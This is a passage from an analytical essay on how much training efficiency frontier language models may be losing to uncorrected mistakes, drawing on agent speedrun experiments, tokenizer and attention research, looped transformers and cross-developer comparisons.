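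METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve the speedrun code of March 2026, which took 85.56 seconds. The models typically spent 70% to 90% of the money on experiments. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR timed their final programs again. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, achieved a real speed-up of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 achieved about 1%. Their expenditure horizons were $3,300 and $2,300, respectively. At METR's estimated price, a person with the full $10,000 would have gained about 4%.

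These horizons depend heavily on the assumed price of human work. If a 1% gain cost a person $1,000 instead of $2,500, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120, and at $10,000 it would be $14,400. The speed-ups don't depend on that assumption, but some were of poor quality. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of the gain from Opus 4.8 and half of the gain from GPT-5.5, and described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

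Other results suggest that the agents missed improvements that were still available, so their small gains reflect their own limits as much as the state of the code. Contributors to the speedrun later cut the same code from 85.6 to 67.6 seconds in small steps, before the big jumps came. METR's agents found almost none of this 21% reduction.

AI agents are also quickly getting better at finding these mistakes. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* compares 18 models on an optimiser-focused version of the contest. Within 24 hours, GPT-5.5 closed about 8% of the gap between the starting code and the best human result, Opus 4.8 about 16%, and the newer Claude Fable 5 about 41%. After nearly nine days and 811 experiments, Fable 5 had closed 82%. Catching up with people is easier than overtaking them, since a model may have seen their solutions in its training data. But this generation of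 agents can probably find mistakes in well-tuned code that add up to much more than the 1.5% that METR measured.

### Are large developers' settings any better?

Karpathy's agent worked on 630 lines of code, and a handful of enthusiasts did most of the work on the speedrun. OpenAI or Anthropic can afford to tune much more carefully, and they have far more to gain. On a $100 million training run, a 1% improvement saves $1 million, which is 400 times the labour cost of finding a 1% improvement in the speedrun. The speedrun had taken about 1,650 hours of work by April 2026, or $250,000. A frontier developer could spend many times that, and if one has, it probably ran out of large, cheap gains long ago.

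The best evidence against this is the 2022 test of μP, because OpenAI had chosen the original settings. Even there, retuning was worth a factor of two at most. The test used the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, and OpenAI may have taken more care over the largest version. But OpenAI had less opportunity to experiment with that version, since tuning takes more compute as models grow.

Karpathy's agent could run 700 experiments because each lasted five minutes. If each were a full three-month training run, running them one after another would take 175 years, so developers have to carry settings over from small models to large ones. *Nanochat miniseries (Karpathy's discussion on GitHub)* (2026) recommends building a family of models, from small to large, with the amount of computation as the only control. A developer can then check that the family improves smoothly before paying for "the big run".

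This doesn't always work even for small increases in model size. nanochat's original batch of half a million tokens suited a 12-layer model, and Karpathy used it for one with 26 layers until experiments showed that a million worked better for the larger model. The correction saved about 5% of the training time. The disputed scaling rule of 2020 had a related cause, since Kaplan and colleagues used the same batch size for every model.

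Careful measurement doesn't guarantee good settings either. In *Scaling Laws for Optimal LR and Batch Size*, Lingle trained 1,456 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted formulas for the best learning rate and batch size. In a test on a model with 4.7 billion parameters, the predicted learning rate was wrong by a factor of about four. Frontier developers have better data than Lingle, but they also have to extrapolate to far larger models.

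A learning rate that is four times too high can make training collapse, so the developer notices and lowers it. If the rate is four times too low, the model usually just learns more slowly, and the loss curve still looks normal. Any learning-rate errors that remain in the largest models are therefore more likely to be on the low side, where the only symptom is a somewhat weaker model.

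## Known design flaws that stay in place

Developers knowingly leave some weaknesses in place, whereas a learning rate that is too low can persist because nobody notices it. The known flaws would support the argument for a jump only if they greatly reduced capability and were easy to correct. Researchers have tried to fix several: the way models split text into tokens, the requirement that attention weights add up to one, and the fact that networks run each layer once and stop learning when training ends.

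### How tokens hide letters and digits

Most language models split text into units called tokens, using byte-pair encoding (BPE). BPE starts with single bytes as its tokens (in English, a byte is usually one character). It finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large sample of text, such as "t" and "h", and adds "th" to the vocabulary as a new token. Then it counts again, and might merge "th" with "e". It stops when the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, typically 50,000 to 200,000 tokens according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers. The model receives only each token's number in the vocabulary, and that number contains no information about the token's spelling.

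*State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) discusses the famous problem of counting the letter r in "strawberry". BPE typically splits the word into "st", "raw" and "berry", so to count correctly, a model must have learned from other text that the second token contains one r and the third contains two. In the paper's test, a standard model spelled out S-T-R-A-W-B-E-R-R-Y correctly but still counted two.

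Tokenizers can also split numbers in confusing ways. The blog post *bpe blues +* reports that an early GPT tokenizer split about 96% of four-digit numbers into two tokens, but split 4761 into "4", "76" and "1". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a token for every number of up to three digits, but grouped digits from the left. In 1234 + 98765, this gives "123", "4" and "987", "65", so digits with the same place value end up in different positions within their tokens. Commas force grouping from the right, which gives "1", "234" and "98", "765". The model can then add 234 to 765 and 1 to 98. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) found that adding commas made both models much better at arithmetic. LLaMA and PaLM avoided the problem because their tokenizers gave every digit its own token.

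Models learn a lot of spelling anyway. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) cites evidence that their internal representations of tokens encode the letters, especially in larger models. This may be because related words often share no tokens. GPT-2 had one token for "dictionary" but split "dictionaries" into "diction" and "aries", so encoding the letters helped it connect the two. Tokens can't be the only problem, since *SubTokenTest* (2026) reports that even models that don't use tokens struggle with character-level tasks.

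### Replacing the tokenizer

Letting the model read single characters, the obvious repair, makes it much worse at equal computation, because the same text takes more than four times as many steps. For *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026), Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues trained more than 1,300 models that divided text into tokens of different sizes. They measured loss in bits per byte so that they could compare models with different tokens. With 2 × 10^21 operations, their best character-level model reached a loss of 0.903. Interpolation between their results shows that a BPE model needs only about 3.3 × 10^20 operations to reach the same loss, about a sixth as many.

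Their results suggest that BPE vocabularies are slightly too large for big training runs. In the largest runs, a tokenizer with 90% of its vocabulary disabled reached 0.8466, compared with 0.8479 for the full one. Using about 1.05 times the computation would give the same improvement, and the researchers call the differences small.

Other designs keep the sequences short but use a model that learns where to split the text. *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) describes one called H-Net. A small network reads the bytes, and a router starts a new chunk wherever the internal representations of neighbouring bytes differ enough. The main network, which has most of the parameters, processes only the chunks. Another small network turns the results back into bytes. All these parts train together, so the model learns to split text in ways that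 improve its predictions.

Hwang and colleagues trained H-Nets and BPE models on the same text. An H-Net with two levels of chunking averaged 55.5% on seven tests, the same as a BPE model that used 1.6 times the computation per byte. The gain in loss was smaller. The H-Net's loss of 0.743 was halfway between the losses of that larger model and a BPE model with computation similar to the H-Net's, which implies a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.25. H-Net helped more on data that BPE handles badly, such as DNA sequences, where it needed less than a third as much data as models that process every letter separately.

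These gains would be substantial if they held at full size, but the largest H-Net had only 1.6 billion parameters. Meta's Byte Latent Transformer, a 2024 design that starts a new chunk where the next byte is hard to predict, matched token-based models at up to 8 billion parameters.

Simpler designs have done worse at equal computation. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, found that ordinary transformers that read bytes always had a higher loss than token-based ones trained with the same computation. At equal model size, the byte models had a lower loss, mostly because they did more computation per word. A token-based model that ran its layers four times closed most of the gap. Maliyawala and Lisal (2026), in *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data*, trained two models with about 350 million parameters on identical text, one with BPE and the other with fixed groups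 of four bytes. The BPE model's loss was 5% to 9% lower, depending on the kind of text.

However, byte models are better at spelling. On CUTE, a test of manipulating letters and words, Wang and colleagues' byte models scored over 99%, while their token-based models scored 70% to 81%.

A developer can also convert a finished model into one that reads bytes. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) did this with Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, for less than 1% of a typical pretraining budget. Its score on character-level tests rose from 56.0 to 75.1, partly because the training data included extra spelling exercises. Its coding score rose from 39.5 to 40.7, but its mathematics score fell from 55.3 to 48.9.

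### Attention that must add up to one

To collect information from earlier tokens, attention gives each of them a score, s, and turns the scores into weights with a function called softmax:

weight of token i = e^(s_i) / (e^(s_1) + e^(s_2) + … + e^(s_n))

Attention weights are always positive and add up to one, which is awkward if none of the earlier tokens is relevant. Suppose part of the network detects opening brackets, and a text of 1,000 tokens has none. Equal weights would mix in an average of irrelevant information. Models learn to put most of the weight on a token that contributes little, usually the first, because every later token has access to it. If the first token scores 12 and the others score 0, the first receives 99.4% of the weight. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

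Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, a study by Alibaba's Qwen team, added a gate after attention:

output = attention result × g, where g is between 0 and 1

The network computes the gate g from the current token, so it can shrink attention's output almost to nothing when attention retrieves nothing useful. With the gate, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. In a model with 15 billion parameters, perplexity fell from 6.026 to 5.761, and the score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, rose from 58.8% to 60.8%. A smaller version of the gate, with 1.6 million parameters, still lowered perplexity to 5.792, while adding 400 million parameters elsewhere helped much less.

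Qiu and colleagues' smaller runs allow a rough estimate of the gate's compute-equivalent gain, which they don't report. Training a plain model with 1.7 billion parameters on 3.5 trillion tokens instead of 400 billion cut its perplexity from 7.50 to 6.18. By that standard, adding the gate had the same effect as using about 1.15 times the computation in the 400-billion-token run and 1.1 times in the 3.5-trillion-token run. The gain was larger in a deeper version of the model.

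It is unclear how much harm the sink itself did. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the gain to the gate making the network's calculation more flexible, which would help even without a sink. *SMELT* (2026), a study by researchers from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, also cites the view that sinks are useful because they stop deep networks from blending tokens together too much. The Qwen team adopted the repair quickly, using gated attention in its Qwen3.5 models, which were released the year after Qiu and colleagues' study.

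### Running the same layers again

A standard transformer sends every token through its layers once, however hard the next word is to predict. Its parameters stay fixed after training. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Branwen counts both among the severe disadvantages of language models, since a brain can think about a problem for longer and keep learning. Reasoning models partly make up for the single pass per token by writing out intermediate steps.

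Looped transformers repeat some of their layers before producing each token. They save parameters, but every repetition costs as much computation as a new layer would. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, fitted a formula to 116 training runs:

effective parameters = N_once + r^0.46 × N_loop

N_once is the number of parameters the model uses once, N_loop the number in the repeated layers, and r the number of repetitions. With four repetitions, the looped layers perform like ordinary layers with about 1.9 times as many parameters, but take four times as much computation to run. A looped model with 410 million parameters did as well as a plain one with 580 million, but took as much computation to train as a plain one with a billion. It therefore needed about 1.7 times the computation for the same result, which made the fix worse than the flaw in this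 case.

Looping looked better in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their sub-networks for each token. *SMELT* repeated the middle half of the layers once, then made the network narrower and added experts to keep parameters, computation and memory use nearly the same. Looping saved 6.8% to 18.0% of the training computation, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.07 to 1.22, and the gain grew with the amount of training computation. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, 2026) reports that, at equal training computation, a looped model matched the reasoning test results of an ordinary model with about twice as many parameters. Each further repetition helped less, and the paper's formula sets a limit on the total gain.

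Tian, Lu and colleagues challenged the explanation for these gains in *LoopTitan* (November 2026). Their looped model, built with the *SMELT* recipe, lowered the loss by 0.0063 bits per byte. A control with the same depth and budgets, but with separate parameters for every layer and fewer experts, lowered it by 0.0070. Most of the benefit had come from making the network deeper and narrower. The rest came from a scaling factor, which they proved has the same effect as changing the optimiser's settings for the repeated layers. Switching the original model to the Muon optimiser lowered the loss by 0.0236, almost four times as much as the whole looped recipe.

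Most of the apparent benefit of repairing a known flaw therefore came from better settings. But Tian and colleagues' models had at most 3 billion parameters, while those in *SMELT* had up to 54 billion, so looping itself may still help at larger scales. It may also help some abilities more than others. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) cites a finding that, at equal depth, looped models are about as good as ordinary ones at reasoning but much worse at memorising.

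The value of continual learning is harder to measure. A compute-equivalent gain compares models at the end of training, so it leaves out anything they learn later. Developers can already resume training a finished model, but this may damage what it knows. Minixhofer and colleagues attribute most of their converted model's losses to the additional training itself, not to the change from tokens to bytes. Unless a developer already has a reliable way to add knowledge without such damage, the lack of continual learning is a missing invention rather than a mistake in the strict sense.

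### Why developers leave flaws in place

In an online discussion, Branwen described OpenAI's choice of BPE as "merely a quick hack" from around 2017. Early models could take in only about 512 tokens, which single characters would have filled too quickly, and a ready-made library offered BPE. Nobody expected the choice to matter years later, when changing it would make new models incompatible with older ones. Branwen was annoyed by the models' bad poetry, which he blamed partly on BPE, but he thought better tokenizers would bring only small gains on tasks customers pay for. Developers therefore left the problem alone and assumed that some later change would solve it.

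He also gave a counterexample, in which OpenAI changed the tokenizer for Codex, its model for writing code, to suit programming languages. More of a project's code then fitted into the model's limited input, which mattered to big customers such as GitHub. Branwen concluded that it wouldn't be hard to get a tokenizer changed if somebody showed that it hurt performance on an important task that users would pay for.

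Some flaws are hard to fix because developers have tuned the rest of the system around them. When Qiu and colleagues doubled the learning rate of a plain 48-layer model, its perplexity rose from 7.42 to 9.20, while the gated version's barely changed. In a longer run, the higher rate made the plain model's training fail but improved the gated model. A developer who added the gate and kept the old learning rate would have missed part of the gain. Wang and colleagues likewise found that the standard training recipe worked poorly for bytes, and had to change both the training method and the way the model represents its input.

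Researchers usually compare a new byte model with a token-based model they trained themselves. A commercial developer would have to compare it with the best token-based models, which keep improving as other people find better data, designs and post-training methods. Minixhofer and colleagues suspect that this is the main reason all leading language models still used tokens as of December 2025.

Serving costs also favour the present designs. Limisiewicz and colleagues point out that smaller tokens make a model of the same size more expensive to run, because it takes more steps to process the same text. Chen and colleagues' looped model needs only half the parameters but more computation for every answer. H-Net determines byte by byte whether to run its main network, so requests that arrive together may need different amounts of work at each step, while chips are most efficient when they do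 the same work for many users at once.

Short experiments can also make a good fix look bad. In Hwang and colleagues' larger tests, the H-Nets were worse than the BPE model at first. The two-level version overtook it after 30 billion bytes of training text, the one-level version after 100 billion, and a version that split text at spaces after 200 billion. A developer who stopped each test at 20 billion bytes would have rejected all three.

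How researchers test a model can matter as much as how long they train it. When Maliyawala and Lisal gave their BPE and byte models the same context, the BPE model had the lower loss on code, 0.600 compared with 0.656. When they tested the BPE model on longer passages than it had trained on, its loss rose to 0.843, which made the byte model seem better.

Extrapolating from small runs is also risky. Limisiewicz and colleagues fitted two formulas for the best token size, one for learned chunks and one for ordinary tokens. At 10^26 operations, far beyond their data, the formula for learned chunks gives about 2.2 bytes per token. The formula for ordinary tokens gives 0.7, which is impossible because a token can't be smaller than a byte.

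If small tests can't show whether a repair will work in a large run, the developer has to risk a large run to find out. Suppose the run costs $100 million and the repair has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.1. If the repair works, it saves about $9 million. If it ruins the run, the developer loses $100 million, so the repair is worth trying only if the chance of failure is below about 8%. For a gain of 1.6, the developer could accept a chance of up to 27%. Intermediate-sized tests and early stopping reduce the risk, but they take time and money.

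### Low cost or expensive repair

When a known flaw stays in place, we can conclude only that developers expect fixing it to cost more than it would bring in. The flaw may do little harm, or the fix may be expensive.

Much of the evidence suggests the harm is small. Compared with using single characters, BPE saves far more computation than it wastes, and better vocabulary sizes gain only a few percent. Models can learn to spell without a new tokenizer. *From Tokens To Agents* said in March 2026 that language models had been unable to count the r's in "strawberry" "until recently". The benefit of looping may come mostly from settings that an ordinary model can also use. OpenAI's change of tokenizer for Codex suggests that developers do act when a flaw costs them business.

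H-Net is the best evidence for the other reading. A 1.25- to 1.6-fold gain would be very valuable to a frontier developer, equivalent to 1 to 2.5 months of progress at Epoch AI's tenfold annual rate. But the developer would need a new network design, new settings, new serving software and a new pretraining run to get it, with no proof that the gain holds at full size. Loss on English text may also understate the harm from tokens, because it gives little weight to spelling, DNA and other areas where they work badly.

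Gated attention helps to decide between the two readings because it added almost no overhead to a model. In the longest training run, its benefit was equivalent to roughly 1.1 times the computation, and the team that tested it was using it in its main models by the following year. If a gain of that size is enough to justify a fix with so little overhead, the remaining flaws probably offer smaller gains or take substantial resources to fix. Fixing either kind is unlikely to cause a sudden jump in capability.

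This could change if repairs became cheaper. Converting a finished model avoids a new pretraining run, which is the largest expense. But conversion has so far mainly improved spelling, and nobody has shown that it can produce the broader gains that come from training a model with learned chunks from the start.

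## How much capability could be hidden

Most of the pretraining corrections that researchers have measured gave the same benefit as multiplying the training computation by between 1.1 and 3. The total amount of hidden capability depends on how many mistakes remain and how their effects combine. Nobody can measure undiscovered mistakes directly, but three kinds of evidence help narrow estimates of the total: where past progress came from, how much developers differ, and how much more efficiently people learn than AI models do.

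### How losses combine

Suppose a model has ten independent flaws, each of which raises the computation it needs by 10%. Together they raise it by a factor of:

1.1^10 = 2.6

Correcting all ten would give about five months' worth of progress at Epoch AI's tenfold annual rate. But flaws often overlap. For example, if two flaws make training unstable, correcting one may remove most of the instability, so correcting the other would help little.

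Gundlach and colleagues measured such overlap in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* when they compared a modern transformer with an LSTM, the older design. Multiplying the separate effects of the changes predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but all the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain, which is two thirds of the prediction on a logarithmic scale. If the ten flaws overlapped to the same degree, their combined effect would be a factor of 1.9 instead of 2.6. The smaller refinements to the transformer, described in the first section, overlapped much more, and at that rate the flaws' combined effect would be only 1.2.

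Steven Byrnes explains in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the old components worked well together, as did the new ones, so putting one old component into the modern design did more harm than its share of the total. Conversely, combining gated attention with a higher learning rate could gain more than their separate effects suggest, because the higher rate ruined the ordinary model but not the one with gated attention.

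One flaw that gets worse with scale can outweigh all ten. In the earlier example, a developer who used C operations got the benefit of only C^0.9. This flaw reduces effective compute by a factor of 4 in a run a million times larger than the smallest test, and by a factor of 8 in a run a billion times larger.

### Where past progress came from

A 2024 study led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for this gain by testing the main innovations. They took a small transformer, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. The learning-rate schedule made almost no difference, and better normalisation and better optimisers each gave less than a twofold gain. Even with published estimates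 for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs included, the combined gain at this scale was only 76-fold.

They then looked for gains that depend on scale by training transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of similar sizes. Reducible loss fell as C^(−0.093) for the transformers and C^(−0.067) for the LSTMs, where C is the computation used in training. An LSTM therefore needs computation proportional to C^1.39 to match a transformer trained with C. The transformer's advantage grows as C^0.39, or about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in computation. A transformer without the newer components had almost the same exponent as the modern one, so the gain from those components barely depends on scale.

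Extending these lines to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a notable model's budget in 2023, gave the following gains:

| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers sized by the 2020 rule | 352 |
| Correcting the 2020 rule | 3.7 |
| Other changes, including mixture-of-experts designs | 2.6 |
| All together | about 3,360 |

The first two changes make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The total is very uncertain. In one test, changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% gave totals anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Epoch AI also objects that the LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 operations, so the total relies on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude.

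Only the second row clearly involves correcting a mistake, and its value of 3.7 is probably too high. Gundlach and colleagues calculated it with the published Chinchilla constants, which Besiroglu and colleagues had found to be faulty. The refitted constants give 2.35, which would lower the total to about 2,100. On a logarithmic scale, correcting this mistake accounts for between a ninth and a sixth of the progress in the table, and inventing the transformer accounts for most of the rest.

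Corrections may have contributed more than that. Gundlach and colleagues warn that "golden" hyperparameters might greatly narrow the gaps they measured. A 2025 study found that, with the right settings, there is only a very small difference between training transformers with Adam and with SGD, a simple optimiser that researchers had long thought inherently worse for the task. LSTMs might likewise do better with more tuning. The table's total is also 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. If small corrections made up the whole difference, they improved efficiency by a factor of about 1.2 a year. But the 22,000-fold estimate may be too high. Studies of past progress also can't count mistakes that are still in place.

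### Byrnes's breakdown

Byrnes thinks corrections have mattered very little. He argues that everybody knows good hyperparameters are important, so developers have always kept them close to the best values, with the 2020 scaling rule as the one exception. He credits better learning algorithms with less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year, beyond the gain from the transformer with well-chosen settings.

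He checks this against Karpathy's nanochat, which matches GPT-2 for $73 of computing instead of about $43,000. This 600-fold saving could be the product of a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from code that uses the chips more efficiently and 8 from better training text. He chose these factors because they seemed plausible, so the check shows only that his account could be right.

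Behind this is an older disagreement about how research works. One view, which Byrnes associates with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, is that people quickly get close to the best result their hardware and data allow. Christiano wrote in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the computers, software tools and data of 2017, could plausibly have come close to that year's best AI within three years. The other view is that there are always many improvements left, which would take thousands of person-years to find and add up to orders of magnitude of improvement. The hidden overhang is likely to be small if the first view is right. Byrnes thinks the history of language models supports the first view, although he doesn't consider this strong evidence.

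His claim about settings is too strong. Retuning a smaller version of GPT-3 gave up to a twofold gain, and Karpathy's agent found about 20 improvements in code that an expert had tuned for months. But these gains are far from orders of magnitude.

One reply to Byrnes collected figures on what share of their chips' peak speed large training runs reach. The share was 30% in an Nvidia test in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM in 2022 and around 40% for Meta's Llama models in 2024 and 2025. A developer whose chips run at 40% of their peak speed can make training at most 2.5 times faster by improving the code that runs on them. The gain is much smaller in practice because chips have to wait for data from one another.

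### Estimating the backlog from annual progress

Other estimates of annual progress are much higher than Byrnes's 30%, partly because they include gains from better data. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combined many tests into one capability scale and compared each model's score with the computation used to train it. It estimated that the computation needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

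MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that algorithmic progress was 16- to 60-fold per year from 2023 to 2025. It tracks the models that reached each level of capability with the least computation so far, and includes gains from post-training. One critic objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which many people believe were trained with huge amounts of computation to make up for inefficient methods. Progress can easily seem very fast when it is measured from an inefficient model.

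The sixfold figure allows a rough estimate of how much efficiency uncorrected mistakes hide at any time. If corrections account for between a ninth and a sixth of annual progress on a logarithmic scale, as in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, they improve efficiency by a factor of 1.22 to 1.35 a year. Suppose also that developers make new mistakes as fast as they correct old ones, and that each mistake lasts two years, as the 2020 scaling rule did. Uncorrected mistakes would then always hide about two years' worth of these gains, a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. If each mistake lasted three years, as the gradient-accumulation bug did, the factor would be 1.8 to 2.4.

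This estimate relies heavily on a single historical correction. It also leaves out mistakes that nobody ever finds.

### Differences between developers

If one developer needs twice as much computation as another to get the same result, the first developer could make its training at least twice as efficient. The possible improvement may be larger because the more efficient developer may be making mistakes too.

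Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted a formula to the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions:

ln(score/(1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

The period term is progress that all developers share, the developer term is a company's lasting advantage, and the model term is whatever the others don't explain. Dividing a term by 0.79 and raising ten to that power converts it into a multiple of computation. Nvidia's developer term is 1.41, so its models did as well as models from small developers that used 10^(1.41/0.79), or about 61, times the computation. Even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile used computation 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, after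 adjusting for release period.

Most of this probably has little to do with mistakes. Scores rise slowly with computation, so a small difference in score corresponds to a large multiple of computation. For example, a rise from 50% to 55% is equivalent to 1.8 times the computation. A model specialised for another task can also look very inefficient on a general exam.

Some developers also save computation by training on text that larger models have written. Epoch AI gives Microsoft's Phi models as an example, and Microsoft's developer term is almost as high as Nvidia's. Similarly, a small model trained to imitate BERT kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the original training computation. That saving came from having BERT to learn from, so it doesn't mean that Google wasted 97% of BERT's training computation.

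The gaps between frontier developers look much smaller. The coefficients that Mertens and colleagues published imply that xAI is about 13 times as efficient as small developers, OpenAI 10 times, Anthropic 9 times and Google 6 times, so the best is only about twice as efficient as the worst. However, the standard error for OpenAI alone is equivalent to a factor of more than seven, and the study had to rely on outside estimates of how much computation many of these models used.

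Comparing developers also can't reveal a mistake that all of them make. If every company had followed the 2020 scaling rule, none would have seemed inefficient by comparison.

### Computation or algorithms

Mertens and colleagues also conclude that computation explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier. Between the best model in the first part of their sample, Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last part, GPT-4.5, the left side of the formula rose by 2.5. They attribute the change as follows:

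| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| About 5,000 times as much computation | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Difference between OpenAI and Meta | +0.3 |
| Model term | −1.3 |

The negative model term means that GPT-4.5 did much worse for its computation than the formula would lead one to expect.

In December 2026, Kaplan came to nearly the opposite conclusion. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of his article, he wrote that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the growth in capability over the past few years. He thought a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 operations in any training run.

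Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, including some that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Chinese report, attributes this figure to Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish. He added that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it can't see their data. If so, competitors could get more capability from the same compute, but he didn't say how much.

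The two conclusions are about different models. Mertens and colleagues' sample ends in March 2025. It leaves out reasoning models because the researchers had no data on how much computation those models use while reasoning. When they added ten reasoning models, computation accounted for less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor. Kaplan's statement also covers 2026, when most progress may have come from sources other than computation.

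The estimate for GPT-4.5 also matters a lot. Mertens and colleagues assumed that it used 10^27.6 operations, about 40 times the level that most of the 2026 Claude models stayed below. If it used a tenth as much and the rest of the formula stayed the same, the contribution of computation would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, and the model term would shrink from −1.3 to −0.5. They found that computation was still the main factor when they left out every model whose figures came from the same website.

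Even Anthropic's figure is open to doubt. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. But Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that "most" models could exclude Anthropic's largest ones. He guesses that methods new in 2026 were worth a factor of about three, much less than the gap of 40.

Both sides count only the computation that trains the finished model. Kaplan still calls computation perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers also need it for experiments and for generating training data. A company can therefore use a lot of computation to achieve what both sides would call algorithmic progress.

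The effects of algorithms and computation are even harder to separate when an algorithm's advantage depends on scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explains that researchers usually treat capability as algorithms multiplied by computation, and credit algorithms with everything that computation doesn't explain. This doesn't work for the transformer, because its advantage over the LSTM grows with computation. Training the same design with more computation increases that advantage even though nobody has improved the algorithm.

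Scale dependence is probably a smaller problem over short periods. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company's old methods would need 10^26 operations to match a new model trained with 3 × 10^25, so the new methods are about 3.3 times as efficient. At the previous year's budget of 10^25, they are 2.5 times as efficient, so most of the improvement remains at the smaller budget. If actual figures are similar, scale dependence strongly affects an eleven-year total like Gundlach and colleagues', but has much less effect on Kaplan's claim about the past few years.

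Whichever side is right, we can learn little from the dispute about the mistakes that remain. Neither method can detect a mistake before a developer corrects it, and afterwards both count the gain as algorithmic progress.

### Comparison with people

The largest estimate comes from comparing AI models with people, who learn from far fewer words. If a person reads and hears 100 million words while growing up, or about 130 million tokens, then Chinchilla was trained on more than 10,000 times as much text.

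The gap in computation is smaller and much less certain. A common rough guess is that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second, or about 6 × 10^23 in 20 years. That is 160 times less than 10^26. But estimates for the brain differ by a factor of 100 or more in either direction, so the real gap could be very large or almost nothing.

Mistakes in the strict sense probably explain little of the difference in data. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of about 4.1 (a perplexity of 58) after reading 130 million tokens once, compared with 1.97 (a perplexity of 7) for Chinchilla. A better choice of model size couldn't come close to closing that gap. Closing most of it probably requires a method that nobody has invented yet, though Branwen's proposal of a huge network with an unusual learning-rate schedule would mostly use known techniques.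 Byrnes also expects a kind of AI that needs very little computation to train, but he describes it as a new paradigm rather than a repaired language model.

The comparison is also unfair in both directions. Children learn from what they see, touch and do as well as from words, and evolution shaped their brains before birth. But language models learn far more facts than any person knows.

### The range

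These measures suggest a hidden overhang in pretraining worth between about 1.1 and 10 times the computation, with a factor of about 2 as the most reasonable guess:

| Estimate | Equivalent increase in computation | Progress at the tenfold annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.1 times | two weeks |
| Middle | 2 times | three and a half months |
| High | 10 times | one year |

The low estimate assumes that frontier developers have already made most of the easy corrections with automated searches, that the remaining bugs do little harm, and that flaws overlap as much as the refinements to the transformer did. Five flaws that each cause a 10% loss would then amount to a factor of only 1.1.

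The middle estimate assumes that today's developers make mistakes about as large as earlier developers did and take about as long to correct them. It fits the rough calculation of the backlog, the results of retuning GPT-3, and how much the 2020 scaling rule held back the models of its time.

The high estimate is right only if developers have missed a mistake that gets worse with scale. If that mistake reduced training efficiency by a factor of 4, and ten smaller, independent flaws reduced it by another factor of 2.6, the combined loss would be a factor of about 10. The 2020 rule could eventually have caused a loss that large by itself, but DeepMind corrected it when the loss for the largest models was a factor of two or three. A similar mistake could reach a factor of 10 only if it went unnoticed for longer or grew faster.

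An overhang much larger than 10 would require several such mistakes, or bad settings that account for most of the gap between models and people. Both are possible, but there is no good evidence for either.

Mistakes in reinforcement learning could hide more capability, because they can lower the best performance a model can reach, as the experiments with number formats suggested. A range of computation factors can't include such a loss.

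## A test case: the sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its pretraining losses, which is the closest thing to a test of sudden gains at frontier scale. The loss barely changed for almost three years, then fell quickly in 2026. One proposed explanation is that OpenAI had solved some long-standing problems with its pretraining, but several others don't involve mistakes.

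### A plateau and a fall

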